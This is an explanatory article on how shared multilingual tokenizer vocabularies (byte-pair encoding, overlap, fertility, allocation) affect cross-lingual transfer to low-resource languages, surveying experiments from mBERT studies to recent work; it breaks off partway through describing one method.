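# Shared Multilingual Vocabularies and Transfer to Languages with Little Training Data

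## What a shared vocabulary is and how transfer is measured

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Developers fix the tokenizer before they train the model, and it can produce only the tokens on a finite list called the vocabulary. Most multilingual models use one vocabulary for all their languages. This shared vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

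Researchers disagree about whether a shared vocabulary helps or hurts low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text or speech available for training. They also define "low-resource" differently. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical tests in nine languages, classifies Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource, while *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) uses a sliding scale based on how many pages a language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Whatever the definition, a low-resource language rarely has enough text to train a good model on its own, so it depends on transfer, the benefit that training in one language brings to another.

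mBERT and XLM-R, two widely studied multilingual models, were trained on separate text in each language, with no translations to link them. After training on a task in one language, they could often do it in others, which surprised people. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) reviews studies that still conflict on why this happens. The shared vocabulary is one possible explanation.

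How much worse a model performs today in a language with little text depends heavily on the model. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba and 99.2% in Swahili on Global-MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% and 94.0%. Open-weight models tend to lag further. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model does about as well on school arithmetic in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that the largest models of six families score 60–69% in the languages with the least text, where guessing would give 50%. The best of these models scores more than 98% in the languages with the most text.

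### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The best-known way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from an older data-compression method. The procedure is short:

1. Split every word in the training text into characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. The different characters are the first entries in the vocabulary.
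2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new symbol everywhere it occurs, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and four merges produce the pieces "low" and "er" (the latter only at the end of a word). The tokenizer can then cut "lower", which never occurred in training, into those two pieces.

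The procedure does not refer to languages. In a tiny invented example, the training text mixes English and Spanish and consists only of "university" six times and "universidad" four times. Ignoring the end-of-word mark, the vocabulary starts with eleven letters. Every pair of neighbouring letters inside "universi" occurs ten times, because both words contain it, while the pairs in the English ending occur six times and those in the Spanish ending four. The first seven merges therefore all fall inside "universi".

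| Merges so far | English word | Spanish word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 letters | 11 letters |
| 7 | universi + t + y | universi + d + a + d |
| 9 | university | universi + d + a + d |
| 12 | university | universidad |

After seven merges, the two languages share a long, meaningful piece, "universi". After nine, the English word is a single token, while the Spanish word still takes four. If the developer's budget is twenty entries, merging stops there, and the languages no longer share "universi" because the English text no longer uses it. In real text, related words such as "universities" might keep the piece in use. A larger vocabulary can therefore lead to less sharing.

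Six occurrences against four is a mild imbalance. In web text, English can outnumber a small language by hundreds or thousands to one, and since the procedure always merges the most frequent pair, most merges go to sequences that are common in the largest languages. Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, write that a multilingual vocabulary is less likely to contain the morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) of small languages, and tends instead to contain character sequences that are less meaningful but happen to occur in many languages. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, make the same criticism of frequency-based methods in general. The criticism also applies to Unigram, the main alternative to byte-pair encoding, which starts from a very large list of candidate pieces and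 repeatedly discards those that contribute least to explaining the training text.

Developers usually soften the imbalance by sampling. Limisiewicz and colleagues, who follow a common recipe, take from each language a sample of size

$$c_l = c_{\min} \cdot \left(\frac{|C_l|}{c_{\min}}\right)^{0.25}$$

where $|C_l|$ is the amount of text available in language $l$ and $c_{\min}$ is the sample for the smallest language. They had 8.8 billion characters of English and set the minimum at 10 million. English text was thus 880 times as plentiful, but the formula cuts its share of the sample to about 5.4 times that of the smallest language. That is a large correction, though it still leaves English ahead.

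One could also build a separate vocabulary for each language. Sennrich and colleagues tried both for translation. Separate vocabularies were more compact and gave a better guarantee that every token occurs in the training text of its language. A joint vocabulary split a name the same way in both languages, which makes it easier for the network to learn that the two versions correspond. English and Russian have different alphabets, so they first had to rewrite the Russian in Latin letters (romanisation) to get that consistency.

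The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up by token alone, regardless of the text's language. "Pie" means a dish in English and a foot in Spanish, but if the tokenizer produces the same token for both, they enter the network as the same numbers, and later layers have to use the surrounding words to distinguish the meanings. Because training on either language adjusts the same embedding, sharing it may allow transfer between the languages but may also cause interference.

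Researchers can block this route by keeping the languages' vocabularies separate. Limisiewicz and colleagues built a tokenizer that gives each of six languages an equal section of a 120,000-entry vocabulary and marks every token with its language, so the same string in two languages gets two unrelated embeddings. The sections are small because embeddings use many parameters. They account for 192 million of the 270 million parameters in the smaller version of XLM-R, so developers cannot give every language all the entries it could use.

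### Fertility, overlap and allocation

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word of a language. In an invented example, a tokenizer splits the six-word English sentence "The university opened a new library" into seven tokens, because it splits "university" into "univers + ity" and keeps the other words whole. The fertility is 7/6, or about 1.2. The tokenizer splits the five-word Swahili translation, "Chuo kikuu kilifungua maktaba mpya", into twelve tokens: "Ch + uo", "ki + kuu", "ki + li + fung + ua", "mak + taba", "m + pya". The fertility is 12/5, or 2.4.

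A service that charges by the token charges the Swahili reader for twelve tokens, compared with seven for the same content in English. The difference also affects training, because a developer who sets aside a billion tokens for each language gets much less content in Swahili than in English.

Words are hard to compare across languages because a single Swahili verb can express what takes several words in English, and Chinese does not put spaces between words. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) therefore counts tokens per sentence, using sentences translated into every language under study. Limisiewicz and colleagues count characters per token, but characters are also hard to compare, since a Chinese character carries far more information than a Latin letter.

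It is also unclear how much fertility matters for quality. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude from earlier work that it correlates only weakly with performance. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no meaningful tendency for a model to do worse in a language when its tokenizer splits that language more finely than other models' tokenizers do. But in their data, raw fertility had a correlation of 0.8 with grammatical distance from English, and greater distance was associated with lower scores, so their analysis cannot fully separate the effects of fertility and distance.

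High fertility is a symptom of a small vocabulary allocation, which is how much of the shared vocabulary serves one language. Allocation is easy to confuse with vocabulary overlap, which is the tokens that two languages' texts have in common, or the share of the text those tokens make up. Suppose that text in a large language uses 10,000 different tokens and text in a small one uses 4,000, with 2,000 in common. A common formula, which Philippy and colleagues give, divides the shared tokens by all the different tokens in the two languages together, so the overlap is 2,000 out of 12,000, or 17%. If a developer then adds 3,000 tokens that only the small language uses, its allocation rises from 4,000 to 7,000, which looks like an improvement. But the overlap falls to 2,000 out of 15,000, or 13%, which looks like a loss if transfer depends on shared tokens.

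Counting tokens in this way treats a rare surname and a common suffix alike. Limisiewicz and colleagues prefer to compare how often each token occurs in the two languages, with a statistic (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) that runs from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the languages have no token in common. For allocation they rank a language's tokens from the most to the least frequent and take the average rank over its text:

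$$\text{average rank} = \sum_{v} \text{rank}(v) \cdot p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of the language's text that token $v$ makes up. A higher value means that the text draws on more of the vocabulary. In their comparison the Unigram tokenizer produced the most overlap, yet by average rank it gave five of the six languages less vocabulary than byte-pair encoding did.

This makes experiments hard to interpret. Swapping one tokenizer for another normally changes both overlap and allocation, so if the model then does better in Swahili, the gain could come from shared tokens or from more vocabulary for Swahili. Only experiments that hold one of the two roughly constant can separate their effects.

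### Zero-shot and few-shot transfer

In most of the literature, zero-shot transfer means a two-step experiment, which Philippy and colleagues describe. Researchers first fine-tune a multilingual model, that is, train it further, on labelled examples of a task in a source language, often English. They then test it on the same task in a target language without further training. The model has not been trained on examples of the task in the target language, though it has usually been trained on a good deal of ordinary text in that language.

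Some researchers use the same term when the model has had no training in the target language at all, not even on ordinary text. This much harder test shows whether anything carries over to an unfamiliar language. The vocabulary clearly matters here, because a tokenizer without suitable entries will break the text into letters or bytes. A good result in the two-step experiment is not evidence that a model will do well on this test.

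"Few-shot" is also ambiguous. Philippy and colleagues use it for additional fine-tuning on a small number of labelled examples in the target language, which changes the model's parameters. People who work with chatbots generally use it for putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They call a score "zero-shot" when the prompt contains no examples. The results from Anthropic and from Enevoldsen and colleagues are zero-shot only in this sense, and don't show how much Yoruba or Marathi text the models were trained on, which was presumably quite a lot.

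### Bits-per-byte and two transfer scores

Experiments on transfer either count correct answers on a task or measure how well the model predicts text. The basic measure of prediction is the loss. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/16, the loss for that token is 4 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 16. A higher probability gives a lower loss.

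Averaging this cost over tokens is misleading when tokenizers differ. Take 1,000 bytes of text. One tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, which cost its model 4 bits each, or 1,000 bits in all. Another cuts it into 500 tokens at 2.2 bits each, or 1,100 bits. The second model looks much better per token although it predicts the same text less well. Bits-per-byte (BPB) corrects for this by dividing the total by the bytes of the original text:

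$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

The first model scores 1.0 and the second 1.1, and lower is better.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that BPB depends on the tokenizer, though many papers say it does not. Even among models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability, some score better than others, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The best score for such models comes with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries on English web text, 504 on Hindi text and 117,000 on Russian text. The paper also compares 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Their BPB had correlations of only +0.02 to -0.30 with results on four tests, whereas a dependable measure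 would have a strongly negative correlation. This is a good reason to distrust small BPB differences between models with different tokenizers, but it matters less when both models use the same one. Comparing BPB between languages is a bad idea in any case, because the standard text encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a Hindi or Chinese character.

A transfer score measures how much adding a second language to the training text helps or hurts a model's performance in the first. Two versions with nearly identical names are in use.

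Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compare amounts of training. They train a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and note its loss. Then they train a bilingual model on an even mix of the target language and a source language, and count how many tokens it needs to reach the same loss:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{T_{\text{bi}} - 2\,T_{\text{mono}}}{T_{\text{mono}}}$$

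Here $T_{\text{mono}}$ is 42 billion and $T_{\text{bi}}$ is the bilingual model's count. If the bilingual model needs 70 billion tokens, the score is -(70 - 84)/42, or +0.33. Half of those tokens, 35 billion, were in the target language, so the source-language text made up for the other 7 billion. At 84 billion the score is zero, because the model still needed 42 billion target-language tokens and the source text contributed nothing. At 100 billion the score is -0.38, which means the source text hindered learning, as can happen when languages compete for capacity in a model of fixed size (the "curse of multilinguality"). A score of +1 would mean that source-language text was as useful as target-language text.

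A model can have a positive score and still require more training overall. The bilingual model in the example needed less text in the target language, which is scarce for low-resource languages, but it read 70 billion tokens in total, compared with 42 billion for the monolingual model.

von Rad and colleagues instead compare losses at the same exposure to the target language:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

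Both losses are in BPB. A monolingual model that has read 11 billion tokens of French is compared with the bilingual model at 22 billion tokens, 11 billion of them French. With hypothetical losses of 0.900 for the monolingual model and 0.891 for the bilingual one, the score is (0.900 − 0.891)/0.900, or +0.01. They changed the score because a bilingual model may never reach the monolingual model's loss, which would leave the first score undefined.

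Both scores are zero when equal amounts of target-language text lead to equal losses. For the same pair of training runs, they should therefore agree on whether transfer is positive or negative, provided the losses keep falling as training goes on. Their sizes can differ greatly, because late in training the loss falls so slowly that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to billions of tokens. When von Rad and colleagues added English to the training of German, French, Arabic and Chinese models, their average score was about -0.006. That score can't be compared directly with a +0.33 from the other formula, because the two are on different scales.

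Both scores also depend on the direction of transfer. English may help Swahili more than Swahili helps English, and across all their language pairs Longpre and colleagues found no significant correlation between the benefits in the two directions. Fertility can affect the scores too. As von Rad and colleagues point out, a tokenizer that splits source-language text into many small pieces leaves the bilingual model with less source content for the same number of tokens, so a low score may partly reflect poor vocabulary allocation rather than anything about the two languages.

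### Four views of what sharing does

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, argue that shared tokens contribute to transfer, so a large overlap is worth having. Other researchers attribute transfer to the layers that all languages share. They can cite two controlled experiments from 2020, both in the review by Philippy and colleagues, in which changing the overlap made no significant difference. Researchers who put allocation first hold that small languages need more vocabulary of their own, and Limisiewicz and colleagues support this for tasks that deal with single words. Some developers argue for a vocabulary that covers many more languages than the model first learns, because a narrow one leaves the model over-specialised, meaning that it fits its own languages so closely that it adapts poorly to new ones.

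## The view that shared tokens carry transfer

When two languages share a token, training on text in either language adjusts that token's embedding. This alone would help only with the shared tokens. For shared tokens to carry transfer in general, the effect has to spread to words the languages do not share.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, suggested how shared tokens might carry transfer. Suppose that "2019" often follows "in" in English text and "en" in Spanish text. The model then has to predict the same embedding from both words, which is easiest if it represents them alike. Those representations then influence the representations of neighbouring words in each language, and with enough text the two languages move towards a common system of representation. Pires and colleagues had numbers and web addresses in mind as starting points. They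 offered the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

Shared tokens could also help more directly during fine-tuning. In the usual two-step experiment, training on English examples of a task adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in those examples. Swahili test sentences that contain many of the same tokens use those adjusted embeddings too. If the sentences share no tokens with the English examples, fine-tuning still changes the layers above but leaves the Swahili embeddings unchanged.

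These ideas began with mBERT, a model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages with one vocabulary of about 120,000 entries. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks covering 39 languages and reported that sharing pieces of words helps transfer. One example is "DNA", a single entry in mBERT's vocabulary that means much the same in English and Chinese.

Pires and colleagues found less support for this view. They fine-tuned mBERT to find names in one of 16 languages, tested it in the others, and compared the scores with the share of name tokens that the two languages' data had in common. An English-only BERT did worse as that share fell, and scored near zero when the writing system changed. mBERT's scores hardly depended on the overlap, and even pairs with almost no overlap scored between 40% and 70%. That counts against the direct route through fine-tuning, at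 least for this model and task. The spreading effect remains possible, because mBERT had already been trained on text in 104 languages, which contained many shared numbers and names. Testing for that effect would require removing the shared tokens before this initial training.

### An experiment that changes only the overlap

Kallini and colleagues varied the overlap between two languages by renumbering tokens. They split all their text with XLM-R's tokenizer, which assigns a number to each of the roughly 250,000 entries in its vocabulary. When they did not want the languages to share a token, they added the vocabulary size to that token's number in the second language. If "pie" is number 6,000, for example, it stays 6,000 in English text and becomes 256,000 in Spanish text. The text is still split in the same places, and each language still uses the same number of different tokens, so fertility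 and allocation stay fixed while the overlap changes.

They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four models per pair, 24 in all. One model kept all the shared tokens, one kept none, one kept only those with the most similar meanings in the two languages, and one kept only those with the least similar meanings. To judge similarity, they took 100 occurrences of a token in each language, ran the sentences containing them through XLM-R, and compared the token's average representations. Each model had 85 million parameters besides its embeddings, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 6.6 billion tokens.

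The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy. The models had examples of the task only in English, so this is zero-shot transfer in the two-step sense. The table gives percentage accuracy in the second language.

| Second language | All shared | Only similar meanings shared | Only dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
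|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, accuracy in German falls from 69.4% to 35.0% and in Swahili from 48.2% to 33.8%, both close to guessing. The models without overlap had learned the task in English, where accuracy was between 74% and 80% in every setting, but could not do it in the other language. They did not lack capacity either, since separate embeddings add parameters. The English–Swahili model without overlap had 152 million, compared with 124 million for the one that shared everything.

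A question-answering test, which did not include Swahili, showed the same pattern. The score, which measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, fell from 52.8 to 7.5 for Spanish and from 26.1 to 2.7 for Chinese.

### Shared meanings and false friends

Tokens with similar meanings account for most of the transfer, although they make up only 10–20% of the text and tokens with dissimilar meanings can make up nearly 80%. Arabic gives the clearest comparison because the two groups cover about the same share of its training text (10% and 8%). Sharing the similar tokens gave 61.1%, while sharing the dissimilar ones gave 49.4%. In Swahili, the dissimilar tokens cover more of the text than the similar ones (40% against 17%) but still helped less.

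This is expected if shared tokens act as anchors. The words around "Batman" in English and Turkish are likely to be rough translations of each other, so pulling them together is useful. Pulling together the words around "pie" is not useful, because they are about baking in English and about feet in Spanish. In Chinese and Arabic text, the tokens with shared meaning are often English words that writers have mixed in.

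Kallini and colleagues observed the unhelpful kind of pull inside the models. For each language pair, they took the 500 shared tokens whose meanings were most similar across the two languages and the 500 whose meanings were least similar, then measured how similar a model's representations of each token were in the two languages. The representations should be more similar for the first group. They were, by 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations when the languages shared all tokens and by 0.5 to 1.0 when they shared none, so some alignment forms without any common tokens.

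When only the dissimilar tokens were shared, the gap disappeared in Spanish and German and reversed in the four more distant languages, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations. The English–Swahili model represented accidental lookalikes as closer in meaning than real equivalents. Kallini and colleagues think the surrounding words supply enough evidence to correct a false match only in closely related languages.

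Even so, the model with these misleading links scored 43.5% in Swahili, ten points higher than the model with no links. Part of the reason may be that "dissimilar" covers much more than false friends. The dissimilar tokens make up half to three-quarters of running English text, so they must consist largely of very common words and fragments, many of which have no definite meaning that could mislead the model.

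Another part of the transfer may come from the extra training that shared tokens get. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Dutch and English, and gave some words that look the same in both languages either one shared embedding or a separate one for each language. Some of these words, like "winter", mean the same in both languages, while others are false friends, like "brand", which is Dutch for "fire". With a shared embedding, both kinds of word were easier for the models to predict than control words in the same sentences. This advantage disappeared with separate embeddings. For false friends in Dutch sentences, it was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis included how often the word occurs in English. A shared embedding is trained on both languages, which seems to help whether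 or not the meanings agree.

The study tested single-word predictions in a few dozen sentences and changed at most 4.3% of the vocabulary, so it can't show that practice explains transfer of a whole task. But its findings fit the Swahili result. In a language with little text, an embedding trained on the wrong meaning in English text may still be better than one that has hardly been trained.

### How far the result reaches

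The gaps between sharing some tokens and sharing none are about 10 to 35 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gaps between the three kinds of sharing are less certain, because Kallini and colleagues trained one model per setting, and their significance tests account for chance in the choice of test sentences but not in training. In Turkish, sharing all tokens was up to 6.7 points worse than sharing either of the two subsets. This result fits poorly with their general conclusion that more overlap is better, and it could be a real effect or the result of an unlucky training run.

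The models are tiny by present standards, all of them use the same tokenizer, and English is in every pair. Swahili is the only one of the six languages with very little text in the data. The English–Swahili collection held only about 230 million tokens, so training had to go through it 28.7 times, whereas a single pass was enough for Spanish and German. The training text also consisted of translated sentences. Training did not pair each sentence with its translation, but the text in both languages covered the same content, and web text in a low-resource language would rarely match English text so closely.

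The near-total failure of transfer without shared tokens is also unusual. In older experiments, including those in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) and *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021), models transferred well between versions of a language that had no tokens in common. The rival view builds on these results.

A newer study supports Kallini and colleagues, though under rather special conditions. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule of grammar can transfer from one language to another. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is nearer. They trained small models first on a language whose text contained sentences that reveal this rule, and then on English text from which they had removed such sentences. They trained a control model without revealing sentences in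 either language. If the models trained with the revealing sentences pick the right English verb more often than the control, the rule must have transferred from the first language.

Evidence from German raised accuracy in English by 1.7 points when all tokens were shared and by 0.8 when none were. Sharing made a larger difference when English was both the first and the second language. The evidence then raised accuracy by 5.5 points if both stages used the same token numbers. When Yamaguchi and colleagues renumbered the tokens in the second stage, so that English was represented by unfamiliar tokens, the gain fell to 0.8 points. It was 5.8 points when they kept only 1,000 tokens in common.

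So a few anchors can apparently help as much as a full overlap. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the model's inner layers during the second stage, so only the embeddings could adapt. A network whose inner layers cannot adjust to the new tokens probably depends on anchors more than one that learns both languages together. The effects between different languages were also small (the German-trained model reached 54.5%, where guessing gives 50%), and on sentences from real text only the English-to-English effect was clear.

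### Choosing a vocabulary for its overlap

If shared tokens are useful, a developer could choose them on purpose. Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi (2022), in *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages*, changed one line of byte-pair encoding to do so. Their version adds a reward for candidates that occur in both a low-resource language and a related large one. In the version that worked best, the score of a candidate token $k$ is

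$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{j} f_{kj} \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{low}} \; \max_{h \,\in\, \text{high}} \; \min(f_{ki}, f_{kh})$$

where $f_{kj}$ is how often $k$ occurs in language $j$. The first part is ordinary byte-pair encoding. The second takes each low-resource language in turn, finds the large language with which it shares the token most, and counts the smaller of the two frequencies. A token that is common in English and absent from Frisian earns nothing there. Patil and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight ($\alpha = 0.5$).

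In the paper's example, the vocabulary already contains "Uni" and "versit". The English text has "University" ten times and "versity" six times, the German has "Universitaten" twice, and the Dutch and Frisian have one similar word each. The candidate "versity" therefore occurs 16 times, all in English, and "Universit" occurs 14 times across the four languages. Byte-pair encoding adds "versity" because it is more frequent. Under the new rule, "versity" scores 0.5 × 16 = 8 and "Universit" scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 9, so "Universit" is added instead.

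They tested the rule on twelve languages in three families. English, French and Hindi, one in each family, had 160,000 Wikipedia articles each. The other nine stood in for low-resource languages and had 20,000 each, though several of them, such as German and Spanish, have plenty of text in reality. The models were BERT-type, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The table below gives average scores in the nine languages after fine-tuning in the high-resource language of each family. The middle column is ordinary byte-pair encoding with extra copies of the low-resource languages' text.

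| Task | Byte-pair encoding | With extra small-language text | Overlap-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 64.5 | 64.4 | 65.7 |
| Classifying texts | 65.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 52.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Parts of speech | 84.6 | 84.6 | 85.3 |

The gains are modest, but the large languages lost almost nothing. It is less clear that overlap produced the gains, since the new rule also gives the small languages more of the vocabulary. The middle column offers a partial test, because extra text raises that allocation without favoring shared tokens. Extra text produces most of the gain in text classification but none of the gain on the other tasks. However, a method that ignores overlap and sets each language's vocabulary size by how well the vocabulary compresses text did about as well as the new rule on inference and part-of-speech tagging.

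A second experiment by Patil and colleagues is more relevant to low-resource languages. They moved Hindi text to different character codes, so that it shared no characters with text in Marathi, a related language. With 20,000 Marathi articles, this cut the score for finding names from 58% to 17% and for classifying texts from 71% to 30%. With 110,000 articles, the losses were only 12.2 and 2.7 points. The score for tagging parts of speech, which depends more on word order, fell by 7 or 8 points with either amount of text. Shared tokens thus mattered most where text was scarcest, which could explain why earlier researchers, who mostly used large or unrelated languages, found so little benefit from sharing. The test was less clean than renumbering, however, because Patil and colleagues built a new vocabulary after moving the characters, and in it the two languages had to divide entries they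 had previously shared.

In the same experiment with English and Spanish, removing the overlap lowered the XNLI score by 1.3 points when Spanish text was scarce and did not lower it when Spanish text was plentiful. Kallini and colleagues, however, report a loss of 32 points for the same two languages on the same test. Their models predict the next token from the words before it, while BERT-type models fill in missing words using the words on both sides. This difference may help explain the gap, but nobody has yet trained both types on the same text to check.

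### Smaller vocabularies and words that stay divisible

Overlap also depends on the size of the vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, the tokenizer can store a word as a single token that only one language uses instead of splitting it, as in the "university" example in the previous section. *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models* (Cosma, 2026) tested how this affects transfer, using two invented languages so that one factor could be varied at a time over 700 training runs.

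The languages have the same grammar and describe the same small world, and each pair of corresponding words is built from a common stem. For example, the stem "caqujna" becomes "nawcaqjna" in one language and "agcaqujna" in the other. One language supplies most of the training text. Cosma withheld a quarter of the other language's words for properties, so the training text named those properties only in the majority language. Cosma then tested whether the model could produce a suitable withheld word in the minority language, one token at a time, with each correct token ranked in the top tenth of its predictions.

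Vocabularies of 2,048 entries generally did better than those of 4,096 or 8,192. Cosma's explanation is that a model can assemble an unseen word from pieces it knows, and larger vocabularies leave fewer such pieces. To check this, Cosma counted the tokens each withheld word shared with the most similar training word. The average of this count, called the "bridge", had a correlation of 0.62 with success on the test.

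Two other results were less expected. In most settings, a tokenizer trained on the unequal mixture did as well as or better than one trained on equal amounts of both languages. The similarity of the two languages' words also mattered less than vocabulary size or the amount of minority-language text. Similar spelling helps only if the tokenizer splits both words so that they share a token.

These networks have four layers, and the languages are unusually favourable to the hypothesis because every word has a cognate in the other language and there are no false friends. Producing unseen words also favours small tokens more than a task such as text classification would. Vocabularies in practical use are ten to a hundred times larger than Cosma's, and shrinking one to increase overlap would raise fertility (the number of tokens per word), probably most in the languages with the least text.

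## The view that shared layers carry transfer and shared tokens matter little

A multilingual model runs every language through the same layers above the embeddings. Some researchers think that these layers carry transfer and that shared tokens add little. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, suggest that this is because a model has limited capacity and can save some by representing passages with similar meanings alike, whatever their language. The inner layers could then represent two languages similarly even if the languages share no tokens.

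The case for this view began with three studies from 2019, all of BERT-type models.

### Taking the shared tokens away

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* introduced Fake-English, a language made by moving every character of English Wikipedia to a different character code. Fake-English has the grammar, word order and word frequencies of English, but shares no characters with any other language. The researchers trained two-language models that paired either real English or Fake-English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, then fine-tuned them on XNLI, the inference test on which guessing gives 33%. The table gives percentage accuracy in the second language, in which the models had seen no examples of the task.

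| Second language | Paired with English | Paired with Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |

Spanish is the most informative case, because Hindi and Russian already share few tokens with English. On a second task, finding names, the score fell by 2.9 points in Russian and rose slightly in Spanish and Hindi. Transfer between English and Fake-English was almost complete. A model fine-tuned in Fake-English scored 78.0% in that language and 77.5% in English.

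Sentence structure mattered much more. When the researchers randomly swapped tokens within the training sentences, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. When they replaced the second language's text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy was close to chance. As Philippy and colleagues point out, the shuffling probably exaggerates the role of word order, since no natural language has random order. Studies that rearranged sentences into the order of another real language found smaller losses.

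Depth also affected transfer. With the total number of parameters held near 136 million, a one-layer model scored 45.0% in Russian and a 24-layer model scored 67.6%. The deeper model also scored higher in Fake-English, but the gap between the two languages shrank from 21.6 to 11.3 points. This would be expected if a model needs several layers to represent the languages in a similar way.

One result from the same study fits this view less well. Each XNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the Spanish model scored 78.5% when both were in Fake-English and 70.9% when both were in Spanish. With one sentence in each language, it scored only 57.9% or 61.1%, depending on which language came first. If the inner layers represented the two languages alike, mixing them should lower the score only slightly. The researchers suggest that the model may partly match words or phrases between the two sentences,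 which would work only when both are in the same language.

### Separating the layers instead

Wu and colleagues removed shared tokens and shared layers in one set of experiments. They used eight-layer models, each trained on English and one of French, Russian or Chinese, and built a separate list of tokens for each language. In one version, each string that occurred in both lists became a single token. In another, they marked every token with its language to keep the lists separate. Both versions split the text in the same way, so only the overlap changed. They then gave each language its own copy of the embeddings, the lower layers or both. The table shows XNLI accuracy in the second language.

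| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers and all identical tokens | 74.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| All layers, no tokens | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| All layers, but separate embeddings and output | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| Embeddings and the top five layers | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Embeddings and the top two layers | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Only the top two layers | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

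Removing the shared tokens lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Separating the lower six layers lowered them by 12 points in French and more than 30 in Chinese, even though the languages still shared their embeddings.

The second and third rows both describe models without shared tokens, but their results differ by 7 points in Chinese. The model in the second row still predicts tokens from one joint list, and its input occasionally includes a word from another language because BERT-type training replaces some words at random. Something in this setup evidently helps transfer, so languages with "no shared tokens" can still share something outside the inner layers.

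Anchors still helped in some cases. When Wu and colleagues created extra shared tokens by replacing some training words with dictionary translations, accuracy in Chinese rose to 72.1%, from 68.3% for their standard model, but accuracy in French barely rose.

They also tested whether models need to share anything at all. They trained a separate BERT model for each of five languages, then used words matched across 10,000 translated sentences to find a rotation that would map one model's representations onto another's. This let them train a parser or a system for finding names on top of the English model and apply it to rotated representations of text in another language, such as Chinese. The results were usually worse than with a bilingual model, but good enough to show that the separate models had learned similar arrangements of meanings. The method worked best with the middle layers. If models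 form such similar structures on their own, joint training only has to align them.

### New embeddings under a frozen English network

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, went further and used inner layers that had been through no multilingual training. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a BERT-type model on English text alone.
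2. Freeze its inner layers and train new embeddings for a second language, using ordinary text in that language.
3. Put the English embeddings back and fine-tune the inner layers on English examples of a task.
4. Swap in the second language's embeddings and test the model in that language.

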